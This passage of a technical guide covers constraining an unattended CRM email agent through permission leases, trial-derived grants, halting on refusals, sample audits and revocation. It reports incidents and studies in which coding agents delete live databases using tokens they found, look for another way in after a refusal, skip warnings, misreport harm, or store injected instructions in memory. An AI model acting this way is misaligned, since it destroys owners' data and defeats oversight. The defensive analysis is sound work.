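Elastic least privilege, from Parkinson and colleagues, is the fullest proposal for changing an agent's authority. The agent always holds a small baseline of permissions and can request more within an envelope, the outer limit its owner sets in advance. A ceiling, such as the Rule of Two, forbids dangerous combinations. Each extra permission is a lease that expires, after 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing in the proposal's example.

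While the agent holds extra permissions, it pays for them each minute from a budget that gradually refills:

cost per minute = s × (sum of h × w over all extra permissions)

The weight w is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor h starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes repeated requests. The multiplier s equals 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of a forbidden combination that the session already has. So s is 1.5 when the session has one of the three Rule of Two properties and 3 when it has two.

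In a simulated example, a programming agent that has read untrusted bug reports has to repair a public repository. Reading the code uses 1.5 units a minute. Write access adds a second property, so holding both permissions uses 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. The agent reads for six minutes to find the fault, gets write access for six more, and then returns both permissions. This uses 93 units, including a small addition for the second request. Requesting both permissions at the start and keeping them for 20 minutes would have used 240.

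When the budget runs out, the system withdraws every extra permission. This limits how much extra authority an agent can hold and for how long, but it doesn't directly limit harm. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that a disclosure can take only seconds. A mass overwrite can also take only seconds, so the company would still need its cap on writes.

The proposal is supported only by the simulation, not by experiments. The later study by Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues tested one part of the idea, which was to show the agent each tool's cost. It found that labels alone mostly delay the use of powerful tools. This suggests that the enforced limits, which remain untested, would have to provide much of the restriction.

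Elastic permissions are also less flexible at night. If the budget can't cover a request, the system sends it to the owner for approval, and in the example the request expires after 30 minutes. While the owner is asleep, the agent can use only what the owner has already allowed.

### Deriving the nightly agent's grants from trial runs

The nightly job is regular enough that the company can measure which permissions it needs. The company runs the agent under supervision for two weeks, which covers ten runs and about 1,500 emails. During this trial, the agent has every tool the owner thinks it might need, except tools that send data out. All its changes go to the staging area, where a person approves or rejects each one. At two minutes an email, the review takes about 50 hours of staff time. The trial can also serve as the first half of the month-long test of the agent's error rate.

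For each call, the log records the tool, the values, the email, the result and the reviewer's decision. Here is an invented example.

| Call | Times used | What reviewers found | Permission after the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the sender's record | 1,500 | Needed, but 120 senders had no match | Keep, and leave unmatched emails for a person |
| Update a standard customer | 1,330 | Needed | Keep |
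| Set the status "closed" | 35 | Needed, but staff must decide | Propose only |
| Update a key account | 15 | Needed, but staff must decide | Propose only |
| Read a customer's past orders | 210 | The email alone was enough | Remove |
| Merge two records | 2 | Nobody had asked for it | Remove |
| Export the customer list | 0 | Never used | Remove |

The owner keeps only the calls that the agent used and a reviewer judged necessary. The review is needed because an agent may use a tool it doesn't need. If the trial had included a general SQL tool, the log might show 1,330 SQL updates that could all have been made without SQL.

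With these permissions, the agent can finish 1,330 of the 1,500 emails (89 percent) by itself. Staff handle the other 170, which works out to 17 emails and about 34 minutes of work each morning. Before the first unattended run, the owner replays the 1,500 emails against a copy of the database with the reduced permissions. If a routine email fails, the permissions are wrongly blocking an action it requires.

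#### Stopping on a refusal

In unattended runs, the program that handles tool calls should treat temporary faults and refusals differently.

```python
def call(tool, args):
    for wait in (0, 5, 30):                  # seconds
        time.sleep(wait)
        try:
            return tool(**args)
        except TemporaryError:
            continue                         # the model never sees this
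        except (PermissionError, LookupError) as refusal:
            leave_for_person(current_email, tool, args, refusal)
            raise StopSession
    leave_for_person(current_email, tool, args, "service unavailable")
    raise StopSession
```

If the database is briefly unavailable, the program tries the same call up to three times. Repeating an update does no harm because it writes the same status and date. If the database or the tool refuses the call, the session ends and the email goes to a member of staff. Ending the session stops the agent from looking for another way in, which an agent at Anthropic did after an authentication error. The remaining emails have their own sessions and can continue, but several refusals in one night should halt the whole run and alert the owner.

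Progent instead sends the agent an explanation of the refusal so that it can try another way. That suits a task with several legitimate ways to finish. The nightly agent has only one permitted way to change a record, so a second attempt would help little.

#### What two weeks of logs miss

A log can't show that a permission is needed if nothing in the trial required it. If a kind of request appears in one email in 5,000, there is a 74 percent chance that a trial of 1,500 emails won't include it, yet the agent will meet it seven or eight times a year. When a kind of request doesn't appear in the trial, its true rate could still be as high as 0.2 percent, at 95 percent confidence, or about 75 emails a year.

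Some of an agent's needs arise only at certain times of the month or year, so a short trial can miss them. A two-week trial that starts on a random Monday has a 46 percent chance of including the last working day of a month, a 15 percent chance for a quarter and a 4 percent chance for a year. Month-end may bring a rush of payment queries, and customers who renew in January may ask for a call ten months later, which is beyond the 180-day limit.

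Write volume varies too. If the busiest of the ten nights needed 158 writes, a cap of 160 would pass the trial but might be too low at the next month-end.

The company can find these cases without waiting a year by replaying emails from last December and recent month-ends through the staging area, and by asking the sales team which requests come only once or twice a year. It should repeat the trial when it changes the prompt or the model, because a new model may use the tools differently.

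#### Deciding whether to widen a permission

Some refusals will still be mistakes, and a person should decide each time whether to widen the agent's permissions. Widening includes adding a field or a permitted value, raising a cap, or swapping one permission for another that allows something new. The agent can supply the refused call as evidence, but the owner should read the original email before deciding.

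Leaving the limit alone often takes less work. If 12 customers ask in January for a call ten months later, staff can enter the dates themselves in 24 minutes. But if 12 such requests arrive every night, the owner could raise the limit to 330 days and have it return to 180 on 1 February.

Parkinson and colleagues propose a similar rule for permanent changes. When an agent has needed the same extra permission in a set share of its recent tasks, the system suggests adding it to the baseline. It also suggests removing permissions the agent no longer uses. The owner decides in both cases, because a permission the job often needs may still be unsafe for the agent to hold all the time. If all 12 refusals come from the supplier with the unpaid bill, the owner should search the emails for hidden instructions before changing anything.

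## Which failures do the limits prevent, and which do they leave?

Real accidents are a rough test of these limits. In the best-known ones, an agent destroyed a live database, and enough detail is public to work out what would have stopped it. Less obvious mistakes, which stay within the agent's permissions, rarely make the news, and a company has to look for them.

### Agents that destroyed live databases

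On 24 April 2026, a programming agent took nine seconds to delete the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle records. The founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, and that it was doing a routine task in staging, the company's test environment.

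When a credential didn't match, the agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it could also delete volumes. The agent assumed that the deletion would affect only the test environment, but the volume held the live data.

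Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the next day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. He reported on the Sunday that Railway had recovered the data, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026). Railway's chief executive said the recovery took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in touch.

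The two companies disagree about the cause. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway replies that customers could already limit a token to one project or environment, though he concedes that Railway didn't make it obvious which kind to pick. Crane also wrote that Railway stored the backups in the same volume as the data. According to Abdelwahab, Railway had off-site copies too, and the deletion only made the customer's backups look unavailable.

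Keeping the token out of the agent's reach would have prevented the deletion. A narrower token might not have, because a token for managing the live site's domains could still have covered the live environment. Railway's website already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but deletions made directly through its API took effect immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API. The delay helps a customer who notices immediately, as Crane did, but if a scheduled run deleted a volume early on Saturday, the 48 hours would run out before anyone looked on Monday.

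Crane also published the agent's "confession", in which it listed the rules it had broken. A model can write such an account without access to what caused its actions. The main rule the agent quoted prohibited destructive Git commands that the user hadn't requested. Read literally, that rule didn't cover storage volumes.

#### A live database used as scratch space

Three months later, a developer gave Claude Opus 5 direct access to the live database of a personal website. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") that the developer was reworking the site's comparison pages and had let the agent run commands and repair the database's structure. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates the loss to 28 July.

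The agent used Prisma, a database management tool, to compare two versions of that structure. The comparison needed a "shadow" database, a disposable copy that Prisma wipes first, and the agent supplied the live database's address. Prisma reset all 22 tables, which held users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources.

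An account without the right to drop tables would have stopped this. A human reviewer might not have, because the command, `prisma migrate diff`, sounds like a harmless comparison. In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, Madden (2026) blames such losses on tools rather than agents and says that Prisma 8 no longer uses a shadow database. He works for Prisma and is promoting the new version, but one of his observations applies to unattended runs. When a command stops because nobody can answer its warning, the error message often includes the option that skips the warning, and an agent trying to finish its task will then use it.

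Madden also mentions an earlier case. In July 2025, Replit's programming agent wiped a production database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the live system. A company can enforce a freeze by removing the agent's write permission until the freeze ends.

#### A deletion with the user present

Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* describes an incident in which the user was directing the work. Alexey Grigorev wanted a new website to share cloud infrastructure with an existing one, although Claude had advised against it. He had the agent build the site with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud resources, but forgot to upload the file describing the existing resources, so the agent created duplicates.

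Grigorev uploaded the file during the clean-up, and the agent ran a "destroy" command on everything the file described. The command deleted both sites, 2.5 years of records, and the snapshots he had relied on as backups. Amazon's support staff helped him restore the data within about a day. He has since added protection against deletion and now runs destructive commands himself.

The table applies the four views on safeguards to these three losses.

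| Case | Narrower permissions | Emptier workspace | Review of the command | Reversible deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Enough only if the token excluded live volumes | Would have stopped it | Would probably have stopped it | Would have allowed a quick undo |
| Live database as scratch space | Would have stopped it | Enough if the agent had only a test database's address | Doubtful, because the command looked harmless | Backups saved much of the content |
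| Terraform | Would have stopped it | Enough if each site had its own setup | Would probably have stopped it if the reviewer saw both sites listed | Amazon's help made recovery possible |

The nightly agent's database account could not have caused any of these losses, because it can only read six columns and update two. Most of the evidence on agents that damage data comes from programming sessions with a user nearby, so it doesn't show how often scheduled runs fail. A nearby user can do little to stop a nine-second deletion unless the tool waits for approval, but can start the recovery within minutes.

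### What 290 public reports show

Zhong and colleagues, who built YoloFS, collected 290 public reports of programming agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. GitHub issues supplied 205 of them. The rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and the National Vulnerability Database, a US government list of software flaws. The reports cover 13 tools, with Claude Code, Codex and Cursor the most common.

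The researchers classed 158 reports as confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks and 83 as weaknesses that nobody had shown to cause harm. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed its work. The percentages below cover the 207 reports of confirmed harm or demonstrated attacks, and each excludes reports that lacked the relevant detail.

| Question | Answer |
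|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Overwrote or altered data 44%, deleted it 39%, leaked secrets 17% |
| Did the harm reach beyond the project? | Yes 42% |
| How did the agent react? | Carried on unaware 68%, recognised the harm and apologised 21%, gave a false account 11% |
| When did the user notice? | Immediately 83%, later 10%, never 8% |
| Could the user recover? | Easily 31%, with substantial effort 29%, partly or not at all 40% |

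In 79 percent of the reports that describe the agent's reaction, the agent either missed the harm or misreported it, so a nightly summary written by the agent is an unreliable way to detect harm. Confining every agent to its project folder could have prevented harm outside the folder, but 58 percent of the reports describe harm only inside it, where the agent normally needs to write. Preventing some of that harm would require limits on particular files and operations.

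Mistakes far outnumber attacks in this collection. The model took a wrong action in 130 of the 290 reports and failed to follow instructions in 56, while prompt injection played a part in 21. In 28 reports, the tool dropped an instruction from the context when it condensed a long session, so better instruction-following alone wouldn't have solved the problem.

These shares describe what people report, which may differ a good deal from what happens. Users are more likely to report a wiped drive than a wrong date, and they can't report errors they never notice. We therefore can't learn much from the 83 percent who noticed immediately about how long errors last when they are hard to notice. Zhong and colleagues also didn't count the sessions that went well, so their data can't be used to calculate a failure rate. The closest cases to unattended runs are the 80 reports in which users had let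 the tool act without asking them.

*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells products for controlling AI agents. Its count supports the finding that agents do harm without an attacker, but it can't be used to estimate how often they do.

### Wrong writes that every permission allows

Suppose that on 17 November the agent reads a customer's email saying "please call on 3/12". A British reader would take that as 3 December, and an American as 12 March. The two dates are 16 and 115 days away, so the database accepts either. If the agent chooses the wrong one, it has still used the right tool on the right record and entered a permitted value.

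The agent can also write a correct value to the wrong record, as with the two subsidiaries that share an accounts department. The same thing happens when a buyer who writes from a personal email address moves from one customer to another and the database still lists the address under the old employer.

Other errors appear only over many runs. For example, a customer's automatic reply might say "out of office, please try again next week". Each time the company sends its weekly newsletter, the reply comes back and the agent moves the follow-up date a week later. Each change looks reasonable, but after ten newsletters nobody has called the customer. The 180-day limit doesn't help because it resets with every run.

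### How errors build up in long delegated work

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured this kind of accumulation in documents, using editing tasks that a second instruction can reverse. In one task, a model splits an organisation's accounting ledger into a file for each type of expense, then merges the files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger, so any difference in its content is an error.

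The experiment covered 52 fields of work, from accounting to music notation. In each test, a model made 20 edits, in ten such pairs, with a fresh session for each edit. A program scored how much of the original content survived. It ignored harmless differences, such as listing a recipe's ingredients in a new order, but penalised a change from 200 to 800 grams of butter. These are the three best of the 19 models.

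| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |

These three lost an average of about 25 percent of the content, while the average across all 19 models was about half. A short test would have predicted the final results poorly. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 had almost the same scores after two edits, 91.5 and 91.1 percent, but finished at 48.3 and 64.1 percent.

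Results depended heavily on document type. Most models handled Python code without loss, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best overall, reached 98 percent in only 11 of the 52 fields. Giving four of the models basic tools for reading, writing and running code lowered their final scores by an average of 6 points. Laban and colleagues caution that better tools might help. The models they tested all predate Opus 5.

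In most of these tests, the model had to write out the edited documents itself, so it could damage parts unrelated to the task. The nightly agent returns only a status and a date, which a fixed program writes, so the agent cannot corrupt a customer's name while changing a date. An agent that rewrote a shared price list every weeknight would lack that protection, and would make 20 edits in four weeks. The company could avoid much of the risk by having the agent propose individual price changes for a program to apply.

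Laban and colleagues describe the models' errors as sparse but severe, so someone who glanced at a few lines of a damaged document could easily miss them.

### Instructions that one run saves for the next

Injected text can also affect runs after the one that reads it. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely claims the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent with memory may save the claim as a preference and forward every later invoice, long after the email has left its context.

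To test this, the researchers built 155 sequences of office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. Each task ran in a new session that began with whatever the memory system retrieved. The attacker's text appeared in the result of only one tool call, and they measured its effects only in later sessions. All five memory systems tested were vulnerable, to very different degrees. Tailoring the text to a particular memory system increased the attack's success by about 2 to 31 percent.

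Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues also traced how the text survived. Sometimes a later session retrieved the original entry. Other times, the agent acted on the entry and then saved a record of what it had done, which created a new copy. Deleting the original entry would therefore not always remove the attack, and undoing the first bad run's database changes would not change the memory. The owner may have to restore the entire memory to its state before that run.

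The saved text doesn't have to look like a command. In an example from *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), a network document states that re-entering a password at an outside web address is "standard procedure". The agent stores this as company policy, and a filter that looks for instructions would find none. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that attackers could plant false memories in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and that prompt-based defences worked inconsistently.

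Although the nightly agent has no memory and cannot read its own run log, any field that one run writes and a later run reads works as a memory. The status and date fields hold too little to carry an instruction, but a free-text notes field could carry one if the company added it to help the agent understand requests such as "same as last time, please". The agent could then write text from a supplier's email into the notes on Monday and read it on Tuesday, using only permitted writes. The company can prevent this by letting only staff write the notes, or by keeping the agent's own notes out of later sessions.

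### What a sample of 30 rows a week can detect

A person can find many of these errors by comparing the agent's writes with the original emails, but would have to ask the customer about an ambiguous date such as 3/12. At two minutes per email, checking all 750 emails a week would take 25 hours, and checking 30 would take one hour.

The program that applies the changes should keep a list with one row for every email, including those it leaves for staff, because a sample taken only from changed customer records would miss any email the agent wrongly skipped. A separate program, not the agent, picks the rows for the sample each Monday.

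```sql
SELECT email_id, customer_id, outcome, new_status, new_date
FROM processed_emails
WHERE run_date >= current_date - 7
ORDER BY random()
LIMIT 30;
```

If K of the week's 750 rows are wrong, the chance that the sample contains at least one of them is:

1 − C(750 − K, 30) / C(750, 30)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b rows from a. The last column of the table assumes that the same number of rows is wrong every week.

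| Wrong rows per week | Share of all rows | Chance of finding one in a week | Chance within four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 4% | 15% |
| 8 | 1% | 28% | 73% |
| 15 | 2% | 46% | 92% |
| 38 | 5% | 80% | Over 99% |
| 75 | 10% | 96% | Over 99% |

The sample is good at finding a common fault, such as a phrase that the agent misreads every night, but will usually miss an isolated error. Even if all 30 sampled rows are correct, as many as 69 of the week's 750 rows could still be wrong, at 95 percent confidence. After four weeks of samples with no errors, that upper bound falls from about 9 percent of rows to 2.4 percent.

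These figures hold only if the reviewer recognises every wrong row. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers with the best display stopped about 76 percent of unsafe proposals. If the company's staff did equally well, their weekly chance of detecting 15 wrong rows would fall from 46 to about 37 percent.

Because staff check 4 percent of the rows, they see on average one of every 25 wrong rows the agent writes. The company can probably tolerate 25 wrong follow-up dates, but not 25 wrongly cancelled orders. Sampling therefore suits only writes whose errors are easy to fix, and staff should review the others before they take effect.

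#### Sampling where errors are likely

The company can improve its chance of finding errors in the same hour by choosing some rows deliberately. Suppose 40 emails a week contain a date in figures, such as 3/12, and the agent gets eight of them wrong. A random sample of 30 from all 750 rows has a 28 percent chance of including at least one of the eight. If staff instead take ten of the 30 rows from those 40 emails, the chance rises to 92 percent.

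A program can find such emails with a simple text pattern. Other groups worth sampling include customers whose date has moved three times without a call and emails whose signature names a different company from the one in the database. The rest of the sample should still be random, because the company won't have thought of every kind of mistake.

### Totals, alerts and a halt

A program can check every run for errors that make the totals disagree. If the mail server delivered 150 emails, and the agent's program updated records for 133 and left 17 for staff, the totals match. If those two counts add up to only 149, an email is missing. The count of incoming mail has to come from the mail server, since a count from the agent could omit the same email.

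The program should also match each update on the list with an entry in the customer history under the same run. An entry with no corresponding email suggests that something reached the database by another route. For credit notes, the total on the list should equal the total the accounting system recorded that night. Comparing the totals would reveal a duplicate, but not a $40 credit to the wrong customer, because the total would still be correct.

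Alerts on unusual volumes can catch a fault that makes the agent choose one value too often. Suppose that in the trial runs, 20 percent of updates set the status to "waiting", or about 27 of 133 a night. Chance alone would rarely push the number above 40, so a night with 60 should trigger an alert.

A slow drift can pass that test. If the share rises to 25 percent, a typical night has 33 such updates, well below the limit. Over a month of 22 runs, however, the total would be about 730 instead of the usual 585, which chance alone would rarely push above 650. The company therefore needs a monthly alert as well as a nightly one. The monthly alert should compare each month with the trial runs, once the company has checked that those were sound. Comparing each month with the previous one would let a gradual drift raise the baseline.

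#### When to stop the agent

A failed check protects the data only if something then stops the next run from writing. The checking program can do this by revoking the agent's update rights with one command.

```sql
REVOKE UPDATE (status, follow_up_date)
  ON customers FROM crm_agent;
```

PostgreSQL applies this to the agent's next update even if the agent is already connected. To run the command, the checking program needs authority over the customer table. Like the company's other programs, it also needs a password that the agent cannot reach.

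A mismatch in the totals should stop the agent at once, because the totals always agree in a correct run. If the company accepts that about 1 percent of rows will be wrong, stopping the agent after a single wrong row in the weekly sample would halt it in more than a quarter of weeks when nothing unusual is happening. Stopping only after two wrong rows in one sample would cause a false alarm about twice a year. That rule would have an 82 percent chance of catching, in its first week, a fault that affects 10 percent of rows, but only a 12 percent chance if the fault affects 2 percent. A single wrong row should therefore prompt staff to check 20 or 30 similar emails before the next run.

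While its update rights are withdrawn, the agent can still put proposals in the staging area if its account has the right to add them. Staff then have to review every proposal, so they will want to restore the update rights quickly. Before they do, they should find the cause of the error and replay the affected emails against a copy of the database. They should also look for the error in earlier runs, because the sample may have missed it for weeks.
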